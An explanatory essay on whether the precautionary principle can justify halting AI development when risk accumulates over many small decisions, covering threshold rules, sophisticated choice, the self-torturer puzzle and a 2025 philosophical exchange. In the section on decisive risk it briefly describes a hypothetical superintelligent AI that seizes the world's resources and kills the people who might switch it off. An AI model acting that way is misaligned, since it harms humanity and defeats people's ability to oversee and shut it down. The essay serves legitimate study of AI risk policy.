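# Sophisticated Choice and Points of No Return in Precaution about Cumulative AI Risk

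## The precautionary principle, risks that add up, and choice over time

Under the precautionary principle, a decision-maker should avoid an activity that might do very serious harm, or take measures against the harm, even while the science is unsettled. The principle became prominent through environmental policy, and governments and philosophers have since applied it to energy production, biotechnology, medical research and artificial intelligence.

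The precautionary principle is easiest to apply to a single large decision, such as whether to license a new chemical. Many dangers instead build up over a long run of decisions, each of which adds so little risk that a cautious person could approve it. Some philosophers think that AI may be dangerous in this way: no single release of a new system, and perhaps no single year of research, carries much risk of catastrophe, but decades of research may carry a great deal. Whether the principle can work in such a case depends partly on how this year's choice affects later ones. If each year of development makes it harder to stop, a decision-maker who considers only this year's dangers misses that effect.

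### A likelihood, a severity and a response

Public authorities have often waited too long for proof of harm before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example. Regulators could disregard the danger to the lungs until someone established the causal link, and by then it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The best-known legal response is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

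That requirement is weak because it removes one excuse for delay but leaves a government free to delay on any other ground. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists proposed a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under that version, the authorities should take precautionary measures even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

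Neither text specifies how likely or how severe the damage must be before the duty begins. Philosophers have tried to make the principle exact by breaking it into parts. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, follows the philosopher Daniel Steel in treating every version as a "tripod" of a knowledge condition, a harm condition and a recommended precaution. Together these give a conditional rule: if an activity has at least a given likelihood of causing harm of at least a given severity, take the recommended precaution. The likelihood and the severity together form the principle's trigger. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, states the rule roughly as a ban on policies that carry "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm", so the required response is to choose something else. Each user has to decide what likelihood is "suitable". A regulator might set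 the trigger at one chance in a hundred of a thousand deaths, or at one chance in a million of human extinction.

Some philosophers instead read the principle as advice about what to believe when evidence is weak, and others read it as a procedure for deciding who must prove what to whom. The dispute about AI concerns the threshold form, because that form yields a verdict on each choice.

Economists and policy analysts usually judge risky activities by expected value instead. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. This method can conflict with a precautionary rule. Suppose a chemical plant would bring a guaranteed gain of 100 units but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident causing a loss of 50,000. The expected loss is 50, so the plant has an expected value of 50 and the analyst approves it. A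 precautionary rule that bans any activity with at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing more than 10,000 would forbid it. Raising the gain to 1,000 would increase the plant's expected value to 950, but the ban would stand because its trigger doesn't depend on the size of the benefit.

The methods can also conflict in the opposite direction. If the chance of the accident falls to 1 in 5,000 and the gain falls to 5, the expected loss is 10, twice the gain, and the analyst rejects the plant. The precautionary rule now allows the plant, because 1 in 5,000 is below its threshold. The threshold form of the rule does not restrict risks below that level, however many of them a decision-maker takes one after another.

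Expected-value reasoning rests in part on an axiom called Continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that this axiom implies no outcome is so bad that one should refuse every gamble on it. If the chance of disaster is small enough and the chance of improvement large enough, the gamble is worth taking. Some defenders of precaution reject the axiom and hold that some catastrophes outweigh any ordinary gain, however unlikely the catastrophe is. A threshold rule is less strict, because it permits a very small chance of catastrophe and only denies that benefits can justify a chance above the threshold.

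### Risks that add up

Consider a driver who reads messages on the phone on the way to work and back. Suppose that each such drive carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash, and that the driver is a cautious person who refuses anything with more than a 1 in 100 chance of one. No single drive comes near the limit. If the drives do not affect one another, the chance of at least one crash in *n* drives is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance on each drive. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 the formula gives these results:

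| Drives that the driver judges together | Chance of at least one serious crash |
|---|---|
| One drive | 0.01% |
| One month (40 drives) | 0.4% |
| One year (500 drives) | 4.9% |
| Ten years (5,000 drives) | 39% |

The driver's rule allows every drive and every month of driving but forbids the year. The rows differ only in how many drives the driver considers at once. The scope of the principle is the set of choices to which somebody applies it as a unit. A risk is cumulative if it is small for each choice but large for the whole series. Sometimes the harm itself accumulates along with its probability. For example, a river can carry off the waste of one workshop but die from the waste of five hundred.

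The formula assumed that the drives don't influence one another, which is rarely true of habits. A driver who gets away with a risky drive on Monday is more willing to take another on Tuesday. Monday's drive therefore carries a direct risk, the 0.01 per cent chance of a crash that day, and an indirect risk, the chance of harm it adds by making later risky drives more likely. As an extreme case, suppose the first drive is certain to start a habit of 500 more drives in the coming year, none of which would otherwise have happened. Its indirect risk is then about 4.9 per cent, almost five hundred times the direct risk. Writers on AI also call this the snowball effect.

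### Tipping points and points of no return

As an activity accumulates, both the danger and the ability to do anything about it may change abruptly. A tipping point is a level of accumulated activity beyond which the chance of catastrophe jumps. A point of no return is the moment after which nobody can stop or reverse course without sacrifices that no one would accept. People easily confuse the two because they coincide in many stories of disaster.

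Vredenburgh illustrates the tipping point with banks. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time the banking system stayed robust because a bank that ran short could borrow from the others. No failure therefore gave politicians a reason to tighten the rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, the system lost this resilience, and a shock it would once have absorbed could set off a crisis.

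The same example, with invented numbers, shows how a country can pass a tipping point without passing a point of no return. Suppose reserves start at 12 per cent of deposits, the tipping point is 5 per cent, and reserves fall to 4 per cent. The danger has jumped, but the central bank can still order the banks to rebuild their reserves over the next two years, and if no shock comes in the meantime, the country escapes.

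Suppose instead that by the time reserves have fallen to 8 per cent, households have taken out mortgages and firms have expanded on the cheap credit that low reserves allow. An order to raise reserves would still be lawful, and the banks could carry it out, but it would cause a slump, and no government is willing to cause one. The banks are safe at 8 per cent, and stress tests, in which central banks work out what a sudden shock would do, might find nothing wrong. Yet reserves will keep falling towards 5 per cent, because the country passed its point of no return while the danger was still low.

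A decision-maker who watches only for signs of danger will therefore recognize the first history in time, if the signs are good enough, but won't recognize the second until it is too late to act. Anticipating the second requires predicting what people will be willing to do later.

### Three ways of choosing over time

Philosophers and economists have studied predictions of this kind as problems of dynamic choice. The basic problem, as Andreou (2025) describes it in *Dynamic Choice*, is that a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems perfectly suited to serving them.

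The modern analysis began with the economist Robert Strotz. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods and plans to consume it over the coming years in the way that looks best today. He concluded that the person generally would not follow the plan in later years, even if everything turned out as expected, because of how people discount the future, that is, how much less they value a pleasure because it is some way off.

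Suppose a person gives full weight to the current year, 60 per cent to the next and 50 per cent to the one after. In 1956 this person gives 1957 and 1958 almost equal weight, and so saves nearly as much for 1958 as for 1957. When 1957 comes, it has full weight and 1958 has 60 per cent, so the person consumes part of what the plan had set aside for 1958, even though there has been no new information and no setback. Strotz showed that the plans of different years agree only when the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every year of distance, as in 100, 80 and 64 per cent, and saw no general reason why people should discount that way.

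People who fail to notice the pattern in themselves become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who do notice it can either remove options from their later selves in advance or settle for the best plan that they will actually carry out.

A decision tree with two choices illustrates the problem. A society first chooses whether to develop a risky technology or leave it alone. If it develops the technology, it later chooses whether to stop or continue. Developing for a while and then stopping is worth 10, because the society gets most of the benefits and avoids most of the danger. Leaving the technology alone is worth 6, and developing it without end is worth 2. These are the values of the people who make the first choice.

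```
FIRST CHOICE
 |-- stop now ------------------------------> 6
 |-- develop --> SECOND CHOICE
                  |-- stop -----------------> 10
                  |-- go on without end ----> 2
```

In this case, those in charge will see things differently by the time of the second choice, perhaps because jobs and services have come to depend on the technology, and they will in fact not stop.

A naive chooser starts on the best plan available without asking whether anyone will keep to it. The best plan is to develop and then stop, so the naive chooser develops, but the second choice is not to stop, and the outcome is worth 2.

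A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the end of the decision tree. At the second choice the society will continue, whatever anyone intends now, so the outcome worth 10 cannot be reached. That leaves 6 for stopping now and 2 for developing, so the chooser stops.

A resolute chooser plans to develop and then stop, and at the second choice stops because the plan requires it. The result is worth 10. This is consistent with the assumption that the later self will go on, because that assumption was a prediction about people who decide afresh at each point, which a resolute chooser does not do. People have long disputed whether a person can choose like that, let alone a society whose later choices fall to a different government.

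Sophisticated choice does not always favour stopping early, because it depends on a forecast of later choices, and that forecast may be hopeful. If the chance that the society will stop at the second choice is *q*, then developing is worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 8*q*. This exceeds 6 when *q* is greater than one half. With these numbers, a sophisticated chooser goes ahead whenever a later stop is more likely than not, so the decision now depends on the estimate of *q*.

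The literature usually illustrates this with Homer's story of Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay for ever. He would most like to hear them unbound and then sail home. But he predicts that once he has heard them he will not want to leave, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz used lines from this episode as the epigraph to his paper, and *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) cites later work that used it to distinguish naive from sophisticated choice. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a naive Ulysses counts hearing the Sirens unbound and then sailing home among his options, while a sophisticated one gives it a probability of zero.

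The rope adds a branch to the tree above. It takes away the second choice, but Ulysses suffers some discomfort and humiliation. If the society in the example could bind itself today to stop at a given date, and lost 1 by doing so, a sophisticated chooser would develop under that limit and end with 9. A cap is such a limit, because the decision-maker fixes it in advance and later decision-makers cannot adjust it for a time.

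### The exchange of 2025

The precautionary principle and sophisticated choice came together in an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne opened it with an article on how humanity might survive AI. They begin from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise turns out false, and the article describes four main ways in which that could happen:

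- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research into AI systems that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful systems exist, and people can reliably detect and disable any that have the goal of destroying humanity.

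The article looks ahead a few thousand years, so a ban would have to last. In a commentary on the article, Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle could lead governments to such a ban, since each single choice about AI may add too little risk to trigger the principle. In their reply that December, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne share this doubt about actual politics, but maintain that the principle, ideally applied, would require a ban at some point, partly because each year of AI development makes further development more likely.

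## The view that no single step sets off the principle

Precautionary principles are appealing partly because they seem to stop people from putting off action on a danger, especially one that is hard to quantify. In *Time for Caution* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma doubts that they can do this. A risk that is likely and harmful enough to trigger a precautionary principle has typically built up over time, so a principle applied to one choice at a time will often forbid nothing. Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to constrain a whole series of choices, which requires more structure than the usual formulations provide.

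Thoma then argues that even the improved principle invites procrastination. Its thresholds of harm and likelihood are vague, and people will often fail to follow it if they ignore bygone risk, which is past risk that did not end in harm. Vredenburgh's case against relying on the principle for AI builds on this argument.

### A risk of 0.2 per cent a year

Suppose a government refuses to accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each year of AI development carries a 0.2 per cent chance. Both numbers are invented. If the risks in different years are independent, the chance of catastrophe over *n* years is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

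| Year about to begin | Chance in that year alone | Chance over all years up to the end of that one, as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.996% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.19% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 2.18% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% |

If a government judges the whole programme in advance, it will allow five years of development and forbid a sixth. If it instead decides each January about the coming year alone, it finds a risk of 0.2 per cent every time, a fifth of its limit, so its rule never requires it to stop. Over 50 years, the total risk is more than nine times the limit.

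Looking further ahead does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the government makes five-year plans. In the first January, the next five years carry a risk of 0.996 per cent, just under the limit, so the government approves them and intends to stop when they end. A year later, nothing has gone wrong and four years of the plan remain. If the government added a year, it would again have five years ahead with the same risk, so it adds one. It can do this every January for ever, each time sincerely intending to stop within five years.

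To stop on time, the government has to count the years it has already survived. The official can object that everyone knows those years did not bring a catastrophe, and that the 1.19 per cent in the table is the chance as calculated before the first year. The official is right about the probabilities. Counting past risk also has an odd result. A second country that has done no AI research might now want to begin, with the same technology and the same yearly risk to its own people. If past risk counts, the rule forbids the first country a sixth year but allows the second country its first, although both face the same danger and the same benefits from now on. Anyone who wants to limit total risk has to accept this result, because a government that ignores past risk will never reach its limit.

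Real triggers are seldom as exact as the one in this example. In Vredenburgh's account of Thoma's argument, even someone who can tell that the threshold is close has no clear reason to stop, since the threshold probably has no sharp edge and one more system seems too small a step to matter. Suppose the officials agree that a total risk of 0.5 per cent is acceptable and that 2 per cent is not, but have no settled view about the range between. The total passes 0.5 per cent in the third year and 2 per cent in the eleventh. For those eight years, anyone who proposes to stop has no good explanation for stopping that year rather than the next. Climate policy has the same difficulty. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) notes that there may be reasons to set a limit at roughly a certain number, but that these are often "not precise enough to forbid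 a small increase or decrease".

Even if the trigger were exact, the yearly risk would still be uncertain. If that risk might be anything from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, the total could pass 1 per cent as early as the third year or as late as the eleventh. An unprecedented danger has no past cases that could be used to narrow the range.

Vagueness about the threshold does less damage than ignoring past risk. Officials who keep a running total of risk will know by the fiftieth year that they have gone much too far, even if they can't say when they did so, while officials who consider only future risk still won't know.

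### Vredenburgh's argument about scope

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, applies these ideas to a possible ban on powerful AI. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The precautionary principle can guide a decision only after somebody has chosen its scope.
2. The principle itself does not require any particular scope.
3. A single choice to develop or deploy an AI system adds very little risk and brings considerable benefits, so on a narrow scope the principle does not stand in its way.
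4. All such choices together may carry a high enough chance of human extinction for the principle to recommend caution.
5. Because the two scopes give opposite verdicts, no rule that looks for agreement among scopes can decide between them.
6. The outcome therefore depends on cultural and other influences on how far ahead decision-makers look.

On the third point, Vredenburgh goes further and writes that the principle, applied with a narrow scope, is likely to require developing the technology. The threshold form of the principle doesn't support this, because it neither forbids nor requires anything below its trigger. The requirement has to come from another rule, such as a duty to pursue large benefits when nothing forbids it. Many governments act on such a rule. Vredenburgh mentions the pressure to develop AI for economic growth, public services, medicine and the management of scarce resources.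 An official who wants to refuse this year's system therefore has to justify losing those benefits without citing the precautionary principle.

The fifth point concerns what philosophers call robustness. When people disagree about an assumption, they can sometimes find an option that does well whichever of them is right. For example, engineers who disagree about future rainfall may all accept the same height for a dam. Disagreement about scope offers no such option, because the principle allows development under a one-year scope and forbids it under a fifty-year scope. A ten-year scope would be another choice with its own result, not a neutral compromise. The decision-maker also cannot adopt the widest scope as the most cautious one without saying where it ends, because even a risk of one in a million a year passes 1 per cent when added up over about 10,000 years.

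If the principle does not settle the scope, politicians will. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about the result because of humanity's short-term thinking about climate change. The comparison gives some reason to expect a narrow scope, but it does not show that a narrow scope is as reasonable as a wide one. Her second premise is about what the principle contains, so a philosopher could defend a wide scope on other grounds, and Thoma's demand for additional structure leaves room for that. The argument does show that anyone who derives a ban from the precautionary principle must also defend a choice of scope without help from the principle.

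An accident might lead to a ban even if reflection does not, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think this is the more promising route. Vredenburgh agrees but is not much reassured. Suppose a regulator believes that only an accident could rally support for a ban, and so leaves safety rules weak in the hope of one. The regulator then seems to use the people harmed by the accident as mere means to the safety of others, which many moral theories forbid. A regulator who keeps the rules weak for the sake of economic growth does not intend anyone's injury, and may escape this objection. But then an accident would have to happen by luck, and be severe enough to bring about a ban without being the catastrophe the ban was supposed to prevent.

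### Decisive and accumulative risk

The scope of a decision can also be too narrow because it covers enough years but too few parts of society. Vredenburgh draws here on Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that has either result. In the best-known example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken the systems society depends on until a further shock causes a collapse.

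Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI assistants and agents run much of daily life. Personalized propaganda and convincing forgeries have made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in democratic governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. None of this threatens human survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Protests and riots follow, and because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle to restore order. Countries absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

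The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to it, but it shows how the third step of Vredenburgh's argument could hold without anyone being careless. A bank approves a trading system, a ministry approves a surveillance system, and a manufacturer puts AI into refrigerators. Each may examine the effects of its own decision over the next 30 years and correctly find no danger of catastrophe, because the danger arises from how the systems interact. Someone would have to judge all these decisions together to discover it, and in most countries no single authority makes them all.

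One might doubt that such a collapse would be severe enough to count, since humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any of them, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

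For Vredenburgh, financial crises are the standard example of this kind of risk. They happen when a shock hits a network of banks that has gradually lost its resilience, as in her story of declining cash reserves, rather than through the actions of a single powerful bank. In that story, no early failure led to stricter regulation. Similarly, the small accidents that might have led to a ban on AI could fail to occur. Vredenburgh also argues that the danger would remain even if technical limits stopped AI from improving, because companies and governments could still make society more fragile by spreading existing systems through more and more of it.

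Decisive risk can be cumulative too. Vredenburgh points out that each choice to deploy a slightly more advanced system may add a little to the total probability of extinction, even if the extinction would be sudden. The example of 0.2 per cent a year has this form. After a safe year, the next year is exactly as dangerous. Decades of falling bank reserves, by contrast, leave the reserves low. A regulator who ignores the past but examines the present carefully can still discover that the system has become fragile and that the coming year is more dangerous than earlier ones.

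This makes bygone risk less of a problem where damage accumulates, provided someone can measure it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that tracking the combined effect of many small disruptions may be impossible, and replies that the difficulty is a reason to develop better monitoring. Vredenburgh likewise suggests something like central banks' stress tests. Such tools hardly exist yet for AI's effect on society as a whole. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to learn which early signals would show that a system is close to a critical threshold.

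### The self-torturer

A rational person can face the same problem even when no politics is involved. The standard example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), in which a person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. As Andreou describes the case, the device has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the self-torturer can try out all the settings, and must then return to the current one and decide whether to move up by one. The self-torturer gets $10,000 for each move up, but can never permanently go back to a lower setting. Neighbouring settings feel the same, but the highest are excruciating.

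Each week the self-torturer has an excellent reason to move up, since $10,000 is a lot of money and the next setting feels no worse. Anyone who follows this reasoning for 1,000 weeks ends up with $10 million and in agony, and would give back all the money to return to setting 0. The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. These preferences form a loop, so the settings cannot be ranked from best to worst.

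A community can be in the same position. Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006) argues that a perfectly united community could destroy its environment, contrary to the usual view that such destruction results from conflicts of interest, in which each person pollutes for private gain and everyone suffers. Suppose the community values both its health and certain luxuries whose production causes cancer. One more month of production will make no noticeable difference to anyone's health, so the community has reason to continue, month after month. Applied to AI, this means that ending competition between companies and between countries would not by itself solve the problem of cumulative risk.

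Quinn's case differs from the example of 0.2 per cent a year in one respect: the self-torturer's pain grows with every step. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman 2012) describes a closer version, in which each cigarette gives the same pleasure and has a small, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to lung cancer. Many smokers would accept the risk of the next cigarette but not the risk of a lifetime of smoking. Yet if the smoker's preferences remain the same, the choice to smoke the thousandth cigarette is identical to the choice to smoke the first.

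They also ask why history should matter at all. An amnesiac self-torturer has forgotten all the earlier choices, attributes the pain to an accidental injury and expects no further offers. It seems reasonable for this person to accept the money each time, even though the result is agony. But the ordinary self-torturer, who faces the same settings and payments, seems unreasonable if they go on to the end. A government that ignores past risk and considers only the coming year reasons like the amnesiac, but without the excuse of memory loss.

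### Which solutions a regulator could use

Some philosophers deny that every step is worth taking, and Budolfson (2024) sets out their argument in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Another $10,000 is worth less to someone who already has several million, while each increase in current adds a little pain, even if the self-torturer can't detect it. At some setting, the pain added by the next step will outweigh the money, and a rational person stops there. Budolfson notes that economists find the best level of pollution in the same way. Pollution is worth allowing for what it makes possible, until one more unit would do society more harm than good.

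A regulator can use this method if each additional step does more harm than the last, as when AI makes one system after another more fragile. The method does not work if the yearly risk is constant. Suppose that a year of AI development is worth 5 units and a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units. At a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the expected yearly loss is 2, so the regulator should continue that year and every year after. If a catastrophe would destroy 5,000 units, the expected loss is 10 and the regulator should never have begun. As long as the numbers stay the same, no choice of numbers justifies stopping after five years. Tenenbaum and Raffman raise this objection with the example of a smoker who, under the standard theory, may rationally smoke either always or never. They find it implausible that someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits must be irrational.

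The economists' solution also has a drawback for defenders of precaution, even where it works. A regulator who adopts it gives up the precautionary principle, because the solution weighs the danger against the benefits at every level of risk, whereas under the principle the benefits no longer count above the trigger.

Budolfson doubts that anyone could recognize the best setting in advance, and instead advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed it, then stopping. He compares the puzzle to a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. On each day *n* the player may stop or stay in. Staying in pays $10,000 if the secret number is greater than *n*, and otherwise costs $100. The sensible strategy is to stay in until the first loss. This works when overshooting does little harm, but fails when overshooting is a disaster. If the penalty were $20 million, the player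 should not play even on the first day, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing that sum costs $20,000 on average, against an average gain of slightly less than $10,000. The first clear sign that AI development had gone too far might be the catastrophe itself, and a regulator could not then stop and keep the earlier benefits.

The advice that transfers most easily is to choose a stopping point beforehand and keep to it, which is the resolute choice in the decision tree with two choices. Quinn recommends this for the self-torturer, and the philosopher Michael Bratman has developed the argument for it. If the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but wants to go on after reaching it, Bratman argues, they should still stop. If they abandon this plan, they can expect to abandon every later one for the same reason, continue to the last setting and regret it. White (2015), in *The Problem of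 Self-Torture*, also discusses when to revise an earlier intention as one approach to the puzzle.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person who passes 25 could simply stop at 26, which is also acceptable and pays more, and that doing slightly better than planned isn't irrational. This objection is strong for a single rational person who controls every later choice, but weaker for a regulator, because different officials, under pressure from companies and voters, will make the later choices. Once one limit has been relaxed, they may well find it easier to relax the next. Bratman's prediction of a slide is therefore more plausible for a government than for the ideal agent of the puzzle.

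A plan also needs a specific stopping point, and vagueness makes any specific point look arbitrary. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh accepts this and suggests that the self-torturer pick a setting at random from a clearly safe region. A regulator could do the same. If any limit between three and six years of development is tolerable, four years is a good choice even though nobody can show that it is better than five. The regulator would only have to defend having a limit and placing it within the safe region.

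Tenenbaum and Raffman think that no such plan is necessary. They compare living relatively free of pain to writing a good book. No single hour of work is essential to the book, but a writer who spends every hour on something more pleasant will never finish it. In their view, a project of this kind requires the writer to work for enough hours overall, and permits the writer to work in any hour even if something else would be better at that moment. A series of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Similarly, the self-torturer must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, but may stop at various points before then.

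This answers the part of Vredenburgh's argument that says the principle will not even permit caution on some scopes. If keeping the total risk low is a legitimate project, a regulator may halt development in the fourth year without showing that the fourth year is especially dangerous. But the regulator is not required to halt in any particular year, and a company that wants one more year can point this out each year.

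Andreou has proposed a firmer requirement, which Budolfson discusses. The self-torturer can sort the settings into categories such as "fantastic" and "terrible", as well as comparing them individually. These categories do not form a loop, and it is irrational to end up in a lower one when a higher one was available. A government could likewise sort total levels of risk into tolerable and intolerable. This would give it a reason to judge the series as a whole, and the precautionary principle does not supply one. Budolfson objects that people in the middle of the series may be unable to tell which category they are in. A government can work out the category before it starts, but only if it knows the yearly risk instead of guessing at it.

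The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a last proposal, that people let a single action stand for many. In Andreou's illustration, the self-torturer has moved up ten settings in ten weeks and begins to see the next move as symbolizing all the moves to come. That move then looks terrible, and the self-torturer refuses it. A regulator could likewise treat approval of one more year of AI development as approval of every later year. But while the connection is only symbolic, a company can answer that this year's approval leaves next year's decision open. That answer would be weaker if approving one year of development made approval of the next more likely.

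## The view that indirect risk must be counted

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) hold in *AI Survival Stories* that a year of AI development makes people more likely to choose development again. In their view, a regulator who counts only the dangers of the year itself therefore leaves out part of the risk. A company that wants one more year can say that approval leaves next year's decision open, but *AI Survival Stories* denies that it stays as open as before.

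### The two points of the reply

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are replying to Vredenburgh, who argued that no single choice about AI need trigger the precautionary principle. They agree with her about politics and add another difficulty. If Europe alone banned AI development as a precaution, the United States and China would carry on and the total danger would hardly change. They disagree with her only about what they call the ideal application of the principle, meaning what it would require of someone who applied it correctly. They think it would require a ban at some point, and they give two reasons.

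One reason to count indirect risk is the snowball effect. Each year of development makes later development more likely, because people build AI deeper into society and so create points of no return. This year's work may carry little danger itself, but it "can indirectly raise the chance of future harms", and the principle should take that into account.

Cappelen and colleagues had already mentioned points of no return in their original article, as an obstacle to a ban. They predicted that as systems become more powerful, people will bring them into their personal lives, public culture and the economy, and will find further development increasingly hard to resist. The reply uses the same prediction to argue for a ban. The two uses are compatible, but together they are discouraging, because the harder it will be to stop later, the stronger the case is for stopping early and the less likely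 anyone is to stop at all.

The other reason is that development gradually increases the risk of very serious harm, so at some point the risk must exceed the level that the principle allows. Cappelen and colleagues grant that in practice nobody may be able to tell when this happens, but they hold that the risk still violates the principle.

This claim about triggers has two readings. The yearly danger might grow until a single year exceeds the trigger, or it might stay small but add up over time. The original article gives some support to both. It argues that more powerful systems bring new dangers, which old safety techniques may not control, and that small risks accumulate over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. If the yearly danger grows, even officials who look only one year ahead will eventually have to stop. If it stays small, they will stop only if they add up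 the risk across years, and Vredenburgh's complaint was that nothing in the principle requires them to do so. On the second reading, the claim about triggers assumes a wide scope without supporting it.

The word "ideal" also needs care, because a perfectly cautious government would stop as soon as the principle required it, however dependent on AI its citizens had become. Such a government would face no snowball effect, or at least no dangerous one. The argument therefore has to be about a decision-maker who applies the principle correctly this year and expects that later decision-makers may not.

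### A looser sense of "sophisticated choice"

The reply introduces the snowball effect as sophisticated choice, the idea that "our decisions today can influence decisions in the future". Decision theorists use the term more narrowly. *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2018) treats naive, resolute and sophisticated choice as three responses to dynamic inconsistency, people's tendency to want something different when the time comes to act.

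Collins gives an example in *Sophisticated present bias*. A person can have $100 in one week or $110 in two weeks. Today they prefer to wait for the $110, but in a week, when the $100 is available immediately, they will prefer the $100. A naive person expects to wait, while a sophisticated person knows from the start that they will take the $100. Both end up with $100, because in this example neither can do anything today to change the later choice.

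A snowball can involve influence without inconsistency, the reverse of Collins's example. Andreou describes a worker who joins a retirement scheme with a large penalty for early withdrawal. Joining makes the worker more likely to keep saving because it makes the alternative more expensive. In much the same way, a country that runs its hospitals on AI makes stopping more disruptive, though unintentionally. A later government may therefore refuse to stop even if it has exactly the same values as the government that began.

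The looser usage therefore helps the argument, which does not depend on governments being weak-willed or short-sighted. But the reply omits a requirement of the stricter theory. A sophisticated chooser must predict what will happen after each option, and development may well resume after a pause. To find out how much risk this year's development adds, a regulator needs to predict what will happen both with it and with a pause.

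### A formula for indirect risk

The reply contains no formula and no figures for the snowball effect. What follows is an extension of its argument, with invented numbers. The risk that a year of development adds is:

**added risk = direct risk + (rise in the chance of continuing) × (risk if development continues)**

The rise in the chance of continuing is the forecast chance that development continues if people develop AI this year, minus the forecast chance that it continues if they pause this year instead.

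Suppose the trigger is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and this year's direct risk is 0.2 per cent. If development continues after this year, it will carry a further risk of 6 per cent, roughly equal to 31 more years at 0.2 per cent. The chance that development continues is 90 per cent after a year of development and 70 per cent after a pause.

| | Develop this year | Pause this year |
|---|---|---|
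| Direct risk this year | 0.2% | 0% |
| Chance that development continues afterwards | 90% | 70% |
| Risk from later years | 90% × 6% = 5.4% | 70% × 6% = 4.2% |
| Total risk | about 5.6% | 4.2% |

This year's development adds about 1.4 percentage points of risk, of which 1.2 are indirect. A regulator who counts only the direct risk approves the development, because that risk is a fifth of the permitted level, but including the indirect risk puts the year over the limit. With these figures, the principle forbids development this year whenever it raises the chance of continuing by more than about 13 points. At that threshold, the indirect risk is 0.8 per cent (13.3 per cent of 6 per cent), and the direct risk of 0.2 per cent brings the total to the limit of 1 per cent.

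The result depends heavily on the figure for later risk. In the original article, a ban is one of four ways in which humanity might survive, so if it fails, three remain: technical limits, alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues imagine several forecasters. One gives each way a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if the earlier ones fail, another 50 per cent and a third 10 per cent. Without a ban, the chance that all three ways fail is 0.1 per cent for the most optimistic forecaster, 12.5 per cent for the middle one and about 73 per cent for the pessimist. For the optimist, even a year that made further development certain could add no more than 0.3 points to the risk, so the snowball effect would never trigger the principle. For the pessimist, a rise of little more than one point in the chance that development continues would be enough to trigger it.

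Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on the model behind these estimates, stressing the limits of "linear" models of risk and the distinction between risk and uncertainty. In the usual sense of these terms, people face risk when they can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and uncertainty when they cannot. If the dangers of future AI are uncertain in this sense, nobody can justify the 6 per cent figure. The formula would still show how the quantities are connected and which of them a regulator most needs to know, but the regulator could not use it to reach a verdict.

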